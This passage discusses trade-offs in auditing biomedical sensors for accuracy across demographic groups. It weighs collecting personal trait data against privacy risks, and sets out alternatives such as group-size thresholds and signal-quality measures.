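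Developers can reduce these risks and still run the audit. They need trait data only for the volunteers in a test sample. They can store that data separately from the recordings and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. However, the smallest groups would then get no published results, and the sensor may be least accurate for them. Recruiting more people from those groups is a better solution.

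Leaving the traits out does not guarantee privacy either. Models can partly predict a patient's ethnicity from vital signs, so a dataset without a race field may still reveal race. The omission most harms people whose signals are weak, because nobody can show that the system ignores them.

For some purposes, developers do not need data on personal traits. Electrode impedance and the amount of light reaching a detector show which recordings are poor, so a developer can refit those sensors or adjust the weight given to those reactions without knowing anyone's race. But these measurements cannot identify someone with a clear signal whose medicine has changed what that signal means. The case for collecting health data is therefore strongest where the privacy risk is greatest, and a volunteer should be able to decline those questions and still take part.
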